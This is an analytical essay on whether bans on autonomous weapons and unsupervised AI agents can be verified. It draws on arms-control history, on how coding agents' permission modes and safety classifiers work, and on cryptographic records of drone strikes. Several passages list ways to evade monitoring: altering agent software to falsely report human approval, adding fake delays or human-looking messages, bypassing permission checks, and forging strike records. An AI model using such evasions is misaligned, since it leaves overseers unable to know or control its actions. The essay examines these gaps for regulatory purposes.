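The military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. By the early 1970s they had agreed limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to distinguish, as armies moved them into silos and space rockets grew larger. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states could make autonomous drones easier to identify by building remotely operated ones without a computer that can recognise targets. But the remotely operated drones would then lose terminal guidance, which makes many of them useful under jamming.

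Autonomy is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe exclude anything that cannot be a weapon or weapon platform by itself, including components and technologies that improve other weapons. They list "guidance packages" among the technologies that improve other weapons, and this category presumably covers the modules on Ukrainian drones. They say including such technologies would have made their theory look stronger than it is, because most would have been in the dead zone and states had never seriously tried to limit them.

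Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless predict that controls on military AI will fail, because the signs of military use would be hidden in source code that states would not disclose. They extrapolate from five episodes in the dead zone, and their prediction is about telling military AI from civilian AI, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons requires telling autonomous military systems from remotely operated ones. For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, although states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. By the same reasoning, a rule on how states use autonomous weapons would be preferable to a ban on owning them.

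### Nuclear plants and spacecraft

Nuclear technology is the best evidence that states can verify limits on something whose civilian and military uses look alike. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1967 a senior US official observed that outsiders could often find a nuclear facility but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspecting it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let states without nuclear weapons keep such plants if they admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

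Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not raise wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Nuclear inspectors can also monitor the production of fissile material, the explosive core of a bomb, which takes place slowly in a few large plants. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on this production with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. The weapons work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as testing of conventional explosives, so monitoring it would require access to many military bases. Adding autonomy to a drone resembles the weapons work. Some proposals treat the computing power needed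 to train AI as the equivalent of an enrichment plant, but training a small network to recognise vehicles probably takes little computing power.

Even nuclear inspections have missed a great deal. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it hid the extent and progress of its nuclear programme from the United States until the 1991 Gulf War.

The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 without reaching an agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that some systems built for other missions were inherently capable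 of attacking satellites, and that this made a comprehensive ban impossible to verify. It added that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian uses of space.

The superpowers signed a treaty on long-range missiles in 1979 and one on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, so hostility between them does not fully explain why they failed to agree on a satellite ban. They may have wanted that ban less. Still, the Shuttle dispute is close to the one over autonomous drones, because the owner of a capable machine could only promise how it would use it.

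### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspections. Satellites and other remote sensors could not reveal what a laboratory was growing, and *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021) recounts that East and West could not agree on on-site inspections. When anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, outsiders could not determine the cause until relations had improved and information became easier to obtain.

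Diplomats later negotiated a protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, but major powers blocked it in 2001 (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, 2026). The technology was part of the difficulty, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of valuable commercial processes (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). Daley also blames ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

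Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention in favour of their theory because of its verification problems. But it also shows that states can agree on a ban in the dead zone if they are willing to go without verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, includes inspections, even though it defines a chemical weapon by its purpose.

### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details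 of permitted missiles.

Inspectors at Soviet missile bases had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile carried in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two apart by their patterns of fast neutrons, which differed because the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one.

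The procedure, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, had four steps:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at Soviet bases. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. On later inspections, the team measured neutrons from outside each canister while the Soviets watched, and both sides recorded the data.
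3. If a reading differed from the benchmark by no more than 50%, the inspectors accepted the missile as permitted. If it differed by more, the Soviets had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could pick one canister at random for the Soviets to open.

The method worked because the number of warheads left a physical trace that inspectors could measure without taking the missile apart. The random opening gave them some protection against a faked reading. The Soviets also could not convert an SS-25 into an SS-20 remotely after an inspection.

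*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this case to argue that AI has no comparable test. Trained experts can check a neutron count against an objective standard, but attempts to interpret neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz are concerned with whether anyone can detect harmful outcomes in advance, while a ban on autonomy needs a narrower test of whether an attack can start without a human command. Mittelsteadt's check on the munitions release is an attempt at such a test.

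The INF inspections ended in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) says that from 2014 the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States could detect a suspected violation without inspectors, but it could not make Russia comply, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

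### Bans without inspectors

Many weapons bans have no inspectors, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons can point to some that have held. States banned expanding, or "dumdum", bullets from war in 1899 and lasers designed to blind people in 1995. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions require states to be open about destroying their stockpiles but not to accept formal inspections. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider the laser ban a success so far and argue that states usually comply because they fear retaliation in kind. They cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

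Fear of retaliation deters violations only if the other side is likely to notice them. An army would probably notice if its soldiers came back blinded by lasers, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one flown by a remote pilot. Lamberth and Scharre consider the ability to verify compliance essential to an agreement's long-term success. They find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, and a drone that can keep searching for targets after jamming cuts its link to the pilot is likely to be very valuable.

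Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight, not even self-reporting or a procedure for raising concerns. They call these agreements fragile. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

The 40% figure measures how often states do without oversight, not how well the resulting agreements work. States may omit inspections because violations would be obvious, as with battleships, or because they could not agree on inspections, as with biological weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would be closer to the biological case. Inspections also do not guarantee that a treaty will last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, provided for independent verification but expired in February 2026 without a successor.

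### Three inspections or seven

Even governments that accept inspections can disagree about how many are enough. During the talks on banning nuclear tests, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The United States suggested 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union responded in August 1960 by proposing three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the proposal the following year, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

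By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was again offering two or three. In a joint letter that April (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963), President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told him that the gap reflected "two different lines of reasoning" but should not be impossible to close. A misunderstanding in a conversation held without an interpreter had made this harder. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Soviet officials believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten.

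The number of inspections did affect the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that seismologists record 50 suspicious events in a year, five of which are secret tests, and that an inspection always exposes a test. Three random inspections would have about a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about a 55% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. But no seismologist could say whether a 28% chance of exposure would deter the Soviet Union, or whether a few undetected tests would endanger the United States. Daley describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Even Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

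Opponents of an agreement can exploit such uncertainty. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, gives the example of exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. The technique was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be for a country trying to cheat. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions that made it look easiest and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject the ban. Opponents of a ban on autonomy could make the same objection to any verification method. NSCAI chose a strict standard, but a government satisfied with a good chance of catching large violations could reasonably choose a looser one.

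The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Three weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where they were willing to do without inspections. The treaty left underground testing legal.

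## Is autonomy easier to see in a commercial AI agent than in a weapon?

A commercial agent's autonomy depends on software at least as much as a drone's does, and a user can switch it on with a keypress. But most commercial agents have to contact a model on a company's servers before every step, so the company can watch them work. If nobody has used a drone's autonomous mode yet, observers have no autonomous behavior to watch.

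### How an agent runs

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, carries out a request:

1. The agent software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the text to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again.
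4. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool request.

One instruction from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model only produces text, and the software carries out the actions. Depending on its settings, the software may stop between steps 2 and 3 to ask the user for permission.

The critics' argument about weapons therefore also applies to commercial AI agents. A model that a company lawfully offers as a chatbot can also drive an unattended agent if someone runs it in a loop that doesn't pause for human approval. An inspector who examined the model would learn almost nothing about whether it was being used as a chatbot or as an agent. A law that followed the weapons talks in defining autonomy by capability would probably cover most current chatbot models.

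Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) also argue, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe five versions of an imaginary research assistant, all with the same model, tools and computer. The versions range from one that suggests search terms while the user works to one that writes the whole report alone.

### One coding agent, three ways to run it

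Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to replace an outdated payment library in an online shop. The permission modes described in Anthropic's documentation give the developer at least three ways to do this.

In manual mode, the agent asks the developer for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so the developer might click "yes" forty times.

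In plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes a plan, but normally edits nothing until the developer approves it. With one click in the approval menu, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent continue in "auto mode". The agent can then work unattended for an hour, while a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews its actions in the developer's place.

A developer can start the agent in auto mode in the evening and go home. The self-driving company Nuro has research agents that work overnight and return finished code for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person, so a blocked agent might wait until morning. To avoid this, a developer can choose a mode that bypasses nearly all the checks.

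The model, the program and the task are the same in each mode. The developer changes the mode by pressing Shift+Tab, or by adding a few words to the command that starts the program. Manual mode keeps a human in the loop, while nobody is even on the loop during the overnight run. The run with an approved plan is harder to classify, because a person agreed to the plan but not to any particular action.

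The provider of a commercial AI agent can see a good deal about its autonomy. Codex and Claude Code are normally hosted agents, meaning their models run on a provider's servers even when the program that calls them runs on the user's computer. With each model call, Codex resends the earlier messages and tool results, along with a description of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask the user. If the user changes the approval setting, Codex adds a message with the new one. But this description is written on the user's computer and Codex is open source, so someone could alter Codex to report that a person approves every command when the software approves them all.

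Timing is another clue. If tool results come back within a second of every request for nine hours, nobody was reading the requests first. A user could add random delays to look attentive, though this would slow the agent somewhat. Auto mode gives the provider better evidence, because Anthropic's servers can run the classifier, and Anthropic then knows that a machine approved the actions. But some of OpenAI's customers choose to have no data retained, so OpenAI would presumably have to check their runs as they happened.

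The developer's employer could choose to learn more. According to Anthropic, an administrator can have Claude Code report each permission decision, the mode in force, and whether a person or a setting made the decision. For Cowork, another of the company's agents, *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that no data flows until an administrator sets up a destination for it. An employer that never set one up might have little to show a regulator.

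Outside websites get the least information. The site that hosts the shop's code would receive the same finished changes, from the same account, in all three cases. Websites can sometimes detect that a visitor is an agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the people. A program trained on these differences detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of the internet company Cloudflare detected only one. But a supervised agent presumably moves the mouse in the same way as an unsupervised one, so the method cannot show whether anybody was watching.

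Few agents identify themselves reliably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 products and found that only seven publish stable identifiers and address ranges that a website can check, while six present themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Websites may also lack the legal power to keep agents out. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon lost its injunction against the AI company's agent after a US appeals court ruled that the user, not Perplexity, accesses a site through the agent. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the court left in place a ruling that lets Perplexity shop on Amazon for its users.

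### What a provider has measured

The best evidence that providers can observe autonomy is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. It also drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, through which other companies' software uses its models.

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

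Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In the terms used in the weapons talks, these users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

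For the API sample, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read each tool call with its context and estimate how independently the agent was working. By this estimate, 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way. Human involvement was more common for the simplest tasks (87% of calls) than for the most complex (67%).

In a sample the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A regulator would probably prefer that error to its opposite, because the check would miss some unattended agents but would rarely flag a supervised one as unattended.

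The API data have serious gaps for a verifier. Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate API calls into sessions, so it cannot tell which actions belong to the same run. It also cannot see whether a person later reviews the output in the customer's own system, or whether a financial trade was real or a test. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data themselves. To protect privacy, the researchers also left out any cluster of activity with too few customers, which would hide a rare violation.

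The study also measured people who had no reason to hide anything. Under a ban, some users would add delays, split a job among several accounts or insert messages that looked human. Nobody knows how accurate Claude's estimates would be for those users.

At the time of the study, Claude Code started in manual mode by default. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans, arguing in part that users approved 97% of permission prompts anyway. By then a quarter of interactive sessions already started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. A ban on running agents without approval would therefore make a large share of ordinary users violators, and a regulator's main difficulty might be handling the number of violations rather than detecting them.

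### What a regulator can demand

Arms inspectors look for a forbidden capability, which a weapon's owner may keep in reserve for years. All capable AI agents have that capability, so a regulator would look for forbidden use instead. A hosted agent has to call its model whenever it works, which gives the provider a chance to detect that use. Suppose a company runs an unattended agent every night, and the provider's automatic check recognises it only one time in fifty. After 200 nights, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. As with the drones, this assumes the checks fail independently. But the provider can at least check every run as it happens, while an arms inspector examines a few drones on the day of a visit.

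There are also few model providers. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A regulator with access to those three companies could reach the model calls of most agents in the index, except where users have switched to a model on their own machine.

A company that refuses a national regulator's lawful order for its records also risks fines or closure, and no treaty body has that kind of power over a state. The United States is the main country with this advantage, because companies incorporated there make 21 of the 30 agents, while Chinese companies make five. Most other governments would have to rely on their power over sales in their own markets.

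Compelling one company may not be enough, because several often share control of an agent. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers build their own agents on OpenAI's models through a product called Breeze. Customers can choose whether actions need approval, and agents that start automatically can run without approval. OpenAI handles the model calls, HubSpot runs the platform, and the customer may be the only one who knows whether an employee reads the results. As Staufer and colleagues point out, neither the platform nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

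Disclosure is less dangerous for a company than for an army, because a regulator who reads an agent's code gains no military advantage over the company. Seven of the 30 agents in the index, including Codex, have open-source agent software, so an inspector can read how Codex handles permissions without asking for access.

Records of what agents do are more sensitive than the code. They may contain a company's unreleased products, a patient's medical history or a lawyer's advice to a client. Anthropic's researchers worked around this by having a model read the data and report only grouped results. A regulator could ask for similar statistics, but to prosecute a particular company it would eventually need that company's records.

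### Agents on the two dimensions

Under the scheme Vaynman and Volpe apply to dual-use technologies, AI agents look at least as hard to control as small drones. Distinguishability is low because supervised and unsupervised agents share the same model, development process and software, and converting one into the other takes a second. Integration is high and rising. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, with the rest spread over areas such as sales, finance and customer service. Running another copy of an agent requires only computing power.

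This would put agents in the "dead zone", where Vaynman and Volpe predict that arms control fails. However, their theory is about rival states that fear revealing secrets to each other, and a domestic regulator is not a rival in that sense. Distinguishability also depends on the observer. It is low for a website, moderate for a provider that sees every model call, and potentially high for an employer that records who approved what.

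The prediction is more worrying for an international ban on autonomous agents. The United States and China would each have to let foreign inspectors examine companies whose models its armed forces might use.

### What would a regulator count?

Counting drones at least establishes the size of a fleet, but counting agents is less clearly defined because a regulator could count products, accounts, running copies or actions.

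The number of products depends on how "agent" is defined. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself, change things on a computer and handle loosely specified tasks, and the product or its developer had to be prominent. They excluded companies' internal systems and tools for a single field, such as legal analysis. They mention another directory that lists over 600 "agentic" systems. Even a complete list would be a poor measure of use, since 13 of the 30 products are business platforms on which each customer may build many agents.

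Providers can count accounts more easily than agents. An Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. These were only some of Claude Code's users, whose number doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of agents. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes users who run a single agent, several in parallel, or an orchestrating program that takes jobs from a queue and needs a person only when something fails.

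Running copies are closer to what people usually mean by "how many agents", but they are hard to count. Codex's requests are stateless: each one contains everything the model needs, so the server does not have to keep an agent running between calls. An agent may also start helper agents that last only a minute, so a regulator's count might change from one minute to the next.

Actions are the easiest thing for a provider to count, and Anthropic's API sample consisted of tool calls. But the total number of actions would be a poor measure of compliance, because a hundred small edits would count a hundred times as much as a single transfer that empties a bank account. A more useful measure would be the share of actions, within a category such as payments, that no person approved. A provider can estimate this share but needs the user or employer to confirm it.

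### Autonomy scales as legal thresholds

A law would also have to specify how much autonomy is too much, and it could use a published scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the standard levels of driving automation, the usual precedent, as an example of a scale that regulation can be based on. But those levels describe a single task, while one agent may do tasks as different as booking flights and rewriting databases.

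The TrustX framework and the AI Agent Index both use Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, which is based on the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, at level 2 a collaborator who shares it, and at level 3 a consultant who comments on the agent's plans. At level 4 the user is an approver who only deals with obstacles and signs off on consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer who can watch the agent but intervene only by shutting it down.

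*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a different scale, from A0 to A4. An A1 agent may only analyse and recommend, an A2 agent acts only after approval, an A3 agent acts by itself within set limits, and an A4 agent can also delegate to others. The paper does not present these levels as universal.

The three ways of running the coding agent show how much the choice of scale matters. The last column uses the scale of Mitchell and colleagues, who would ban fully autonomous agents.

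| How the agent runs | Feng and colleagues | A0–A4 scale | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves each step | Level 1 or 4 | A2 | Fully autonomous, read literally |
| User approves only the plan | Level 3 or 4 | A2 or A3 | Fully autonomous |
| Overnight, no approvals | Level 4 or 5 | A3, or A4 if it directs other agents | Fully autonomous |

Read literally, Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts all three in the top category, because the agent writes and runs code. Manual mode is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user approves everything, as at level 1, but leaves the planning to the agent, as at level 4.

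The boundary between levels 4 and 5 would be easy to exploit. A company could add an approval prompt that almost never appears and argue that its agent was now at level 4. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to decide which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also allow the "user" to be another AI, so an agent that got its approvals from a second agent could be at level 4 with no human involved.

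The line between A2 and A3 is closest to the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it depends on whether the system acts without a person's approval. But A2 also allows "equivalent external confirmation". If an automatic classifier counts as equivalent, a coding agent running all night in auto mode is at A2, and a ban that began at A3 would not cover it.

Experts do not agree on what "fully autonomous" means either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, cites a 2025 paper for the view that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, but Staufer and colleagues rate some browser and business agents at level 5. This disagreement may be mostly about wording, because on one scale in the compendium, a system is fully autonomous only if it can do all tasks without oversight, while level 5 requires only that the user cannot intervene in the task at hand.

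Many products also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. They put business platforms at levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing an agent and at levels 3 to 5 once it is running. They based these ratings on public information and did not test the agents' behavior. A ban on level 5 would have to apply to particular uses of a product, since banning the product would also ban its permitted uses.

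Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level of autonomy by giving it tasks with no help and adding help until it succeeds. A third party could then certify the level. An agent that passes every task alone is at level 5. The result depends on the tasks and the pass mark, so the same agent could be at level 5 on easy tasks and level 3 on hard ones. It also depends on the agent's capability, which the scale was meant to exclude.

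Instead of rating agents, a legislature could list actions that always need a person's approval, such as sending money or deleting records. By Claude's estimate, only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an interest in the outcome, warns that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That objection is much weaker against a rule that covers so few actions.

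## Can records prove that a human decided on an attack?

Inspectors cannot easily show that a drone lacks autonomy, but they might be able to show that a person ordered a particular strike. Gubrud made this argument in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014). He conceded that checking a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical, and proposed checking a rule that an accountable human must decide on each use of force. A state that obeyed the rule could produce a record of each decision. But the state under suspicion would make and keep that record itself.

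### The glass-box scheme

Gubrud and Altmann sketched a solution in their 2013 treaty outline. It applies to remotely operated weapons, which would stay legal, and works in nine steps:

1. States register all their remotely operated weapons with the treaty body.
2. The operator and the commander each have a physical key that holds a code for their identity, and the weapon doesn't work without the keys. One person may fill both roles.
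3. The control station records the video and other data that the operator sees, a second video showing the operator's hands and the screen, and the commands that the station receives.
4. When the operator orders an attack, the station saves the stretch of data that ends with the choice of target and the order to fire. The state keeps this record.
5. A "glass box" at the station stores a hash of the record (a short code that changes if any part of the record changes) and the time of the order. Unlike a black box, it has hardware and software that anyone may examine.
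6. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
7. Immediately after the attack, the station sends its hash and time stamp over the radio link, and the weapon's box stores them too.
8. Inspectors visit periodically, check that the boxes work and download the codes.
9. If somebody later questions the attack, the treaty body asks the state for the original record and computes the hash again.

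The treaty body would hold no videos until the last step, and might never see most of them. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole its database would get "only strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the thief could read the time stamps and learn how often each control station attacked and at what hours, which an enemy might find useful.

### One attack, four outcomes

Suppose an operator fires a missile from a drone at a truck. The operator presses the trigger at 10:42:07.3, and the station's box stores that time with the hash 7F3A (real hashes are much longer). The drone's box detects the launch at 10:42:08.1 and receives the station's hash a second later. Inspectors collect the hashes from both boxes in June, and the treaty body asks for the record in November.

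| What happened | Station's box | Weapon's box | What the treaty body finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator fired | 7F3A, 10:42:07.3 | Shot at 10:42:08.1, then received 7F3A | The record produces 7F3A, and the times are in order |
| The state edited the record later | 7F3A, 10:42:07.3 | Shot at 10:42:08.1, then received 7F3A | The record produces B81D, so it has changed |
| The weapon fired before the order | 7F3A, 10:42:07.3 | Shot at 10:42:05.0, then received 7F3A | The record is intact, but the order came too late to cause the shot |
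| There was no link | 7F3A, 10:42:07.3 | Shot at 10:42:08.1, nothing received | No evidence connects the station to this weapon |

The edited record is the clearest case. If the state cuts a single frame in which the operator is looking away, the hash no longer matches. The treaty body cannot tell from the mismatch what changed or whether a disk fault caused the change, but the state still has to explain it.

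The other two failures are easier to explain away. In the lawful attack, only 0.8 seconds separate the order from the launch. If the drone's clock ran one second slow, its box would record the launch at 10:42:07.1, before the order, and an innocent state would look guilty. A guilty state could make the same excuse, so the treaty would have to specify how closely the clocks must agree.

A missing code could mean that the weapon acted alone, or that the enemy jammed the link just after the operator fired. The station sends the code after the shot, so a code that arrives shows only that the station and the weapon were in contact around that time, not that an order to fire travelled over the link. Designers could strengthen this evidence by making the weapon wait for the station's code before firing, but jamming would then stop more lawful attacks.

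### What a matching hash establishes

A matching hash proves that the record existed when the box stored the code and has not changed since, but only if nobody has tampered with the box. If inspectors download the codes once a month, a state that had broken into its own boxes would have up to a month to prepare a false record. Altmann suggests that states could also put the codes on a national server, from which the treaty body would download them over a secure channel. If it downloaded them daily, the state would have at most a day to prepare the false record.

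The hash does not show whether the recorded scene was real. A state could film an operator at a simulator, or have the operator pull a disconnected trigger and let software fire the missile a moment later. It would need to have the false record ready before the box stored the hash, and the scene would have to match the drone's own data, which has a separate hash. This would be hard to do for a single attack, but perhaps easier for a state that built the deception into every control station. AI-generated video has also made forgery easier than it was in 2013. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that the evidence would be hard to forge.

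Even a genuine record of a genuine order does not prove what the person understood. Designers of commercial AI agents face the same problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes proof that the holder of a cryptographic key delegated authority from proof that a human understood and intended the specific result. It calls the latter an open problem. Similarly, the use of an officer's key in a control station shows whose key it was, and the video may show who used it, but neither proves that the person understood and intended the result.

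### Attacks that nobody recorded

The scheme can protect only records that exist. A state might keep a few hundred autonomous drones off the register, or fire a registered drone from a station without a glass box. In either case, the treaty body would receive no code, and its list would show no sign of a violation.

Altmann says that armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, so the scheme would add little beyond the hashes and the boxes. He offers no figures on how complete those recordings are. An army that keeps videos for training or propaganda can do without some of them, but a treaty body would need them all, because the missing ones might show violations. The scheme also requires the identities of two people and film of the operator's hands, which a unit flying small drones from a trench may have no reason to collect.

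To find missing records, the treaty body needs a list of attacks from another source, such as witnesses, satellite images or wreckage. Suppose a state makes 20 unrecorded autonomous attacks and outsiders independently document 5% of all attacks. The chance that they document at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If they document 10% of all attacks, the chance is about 88%. But the treaty body must then establish who made the attack and that no stored code matches that attack. On a busy front, several codes may have time stamps within a minute of any explosion. Gubrud mentions that the codes could also tie a record to a place, which would make matching much easier but would give the treaty body more sensitive information.

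Registration alone would be a large job, since each side of the war in Ukraine has more than a million drones. Most of them are unlike the large, expensive aircraft that dominated the debate in 2013. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. That is probably true for a large reusable drone, but a tamper-resistant box that inspectors have to visit is a heavier burden on a small drone that flies once.

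Gubrud and Altmann's treaty outline also makes an exception for defensive systems, which could fire automatically at incoming missiles and shells when people are in danger and have no time to react, provided that a human supervises. The boxes would record these engagements too. An engagement whose record contains no order to fire might therefore be legal, and the treaty body would have to decide whether there had been no time to give one.

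### Destroyed weapons and jammed links

A drone that flies into its target destroys its glass box. For such weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before the attack and that the station compute both hashes. This preserves the record, but whoever controls the station then controls all the evidence. The treaty body loses the independent check it had in the example above, where it caught the early shot by comparing two boxes in different places.

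Jamming makes it even harder to prove that a human decided on an attack. If a drone with terminal guidance loses its link on the final approach, the station could still have a record of the pilot marking a vehicle. Under a rule that a human must choose the target, that may be the only moment that matters. But nobody would have a record of what the drone did after losing the link. If it lost sight of the vehicle behind some trees and locked on to another one, the record would show the pilot choosing a target that the drone did not hit.

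A weapon that survives could store its data and send them later. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that drones that lose contact keep their decision records and send them once the link is back. They illustrate this with a fictional rescue exercise and leave lethal weapons to a later paper. A drone that explodes on impact could not send its records afterwards.

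A state that wanted to cheat could exploit this uncertainty by attributing every gap in its records to jamming, and in a war like the one in Ukraine the excuse would often be true. The treaty body could compare the rate of missing records between units on the same stretch of front, since jamming should affect neighbouring units about equally. If one unit lost contact ten times as often as the others, inspectors would have reason to visit it.

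### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious objection is that a person can approve an attack without giving it any thought, and the record will still be genuine and complete, with a matching hash.

The best-known evidence comes from an investigation by the magazine +972 into Lavender, an Israeli military AI system. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with militants, and reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. According to passages quoted in Common Dreams, an officer identified as B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day, mostly checking that the target was a man. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". The officers checked more carefully at first but came to rely on the machine.

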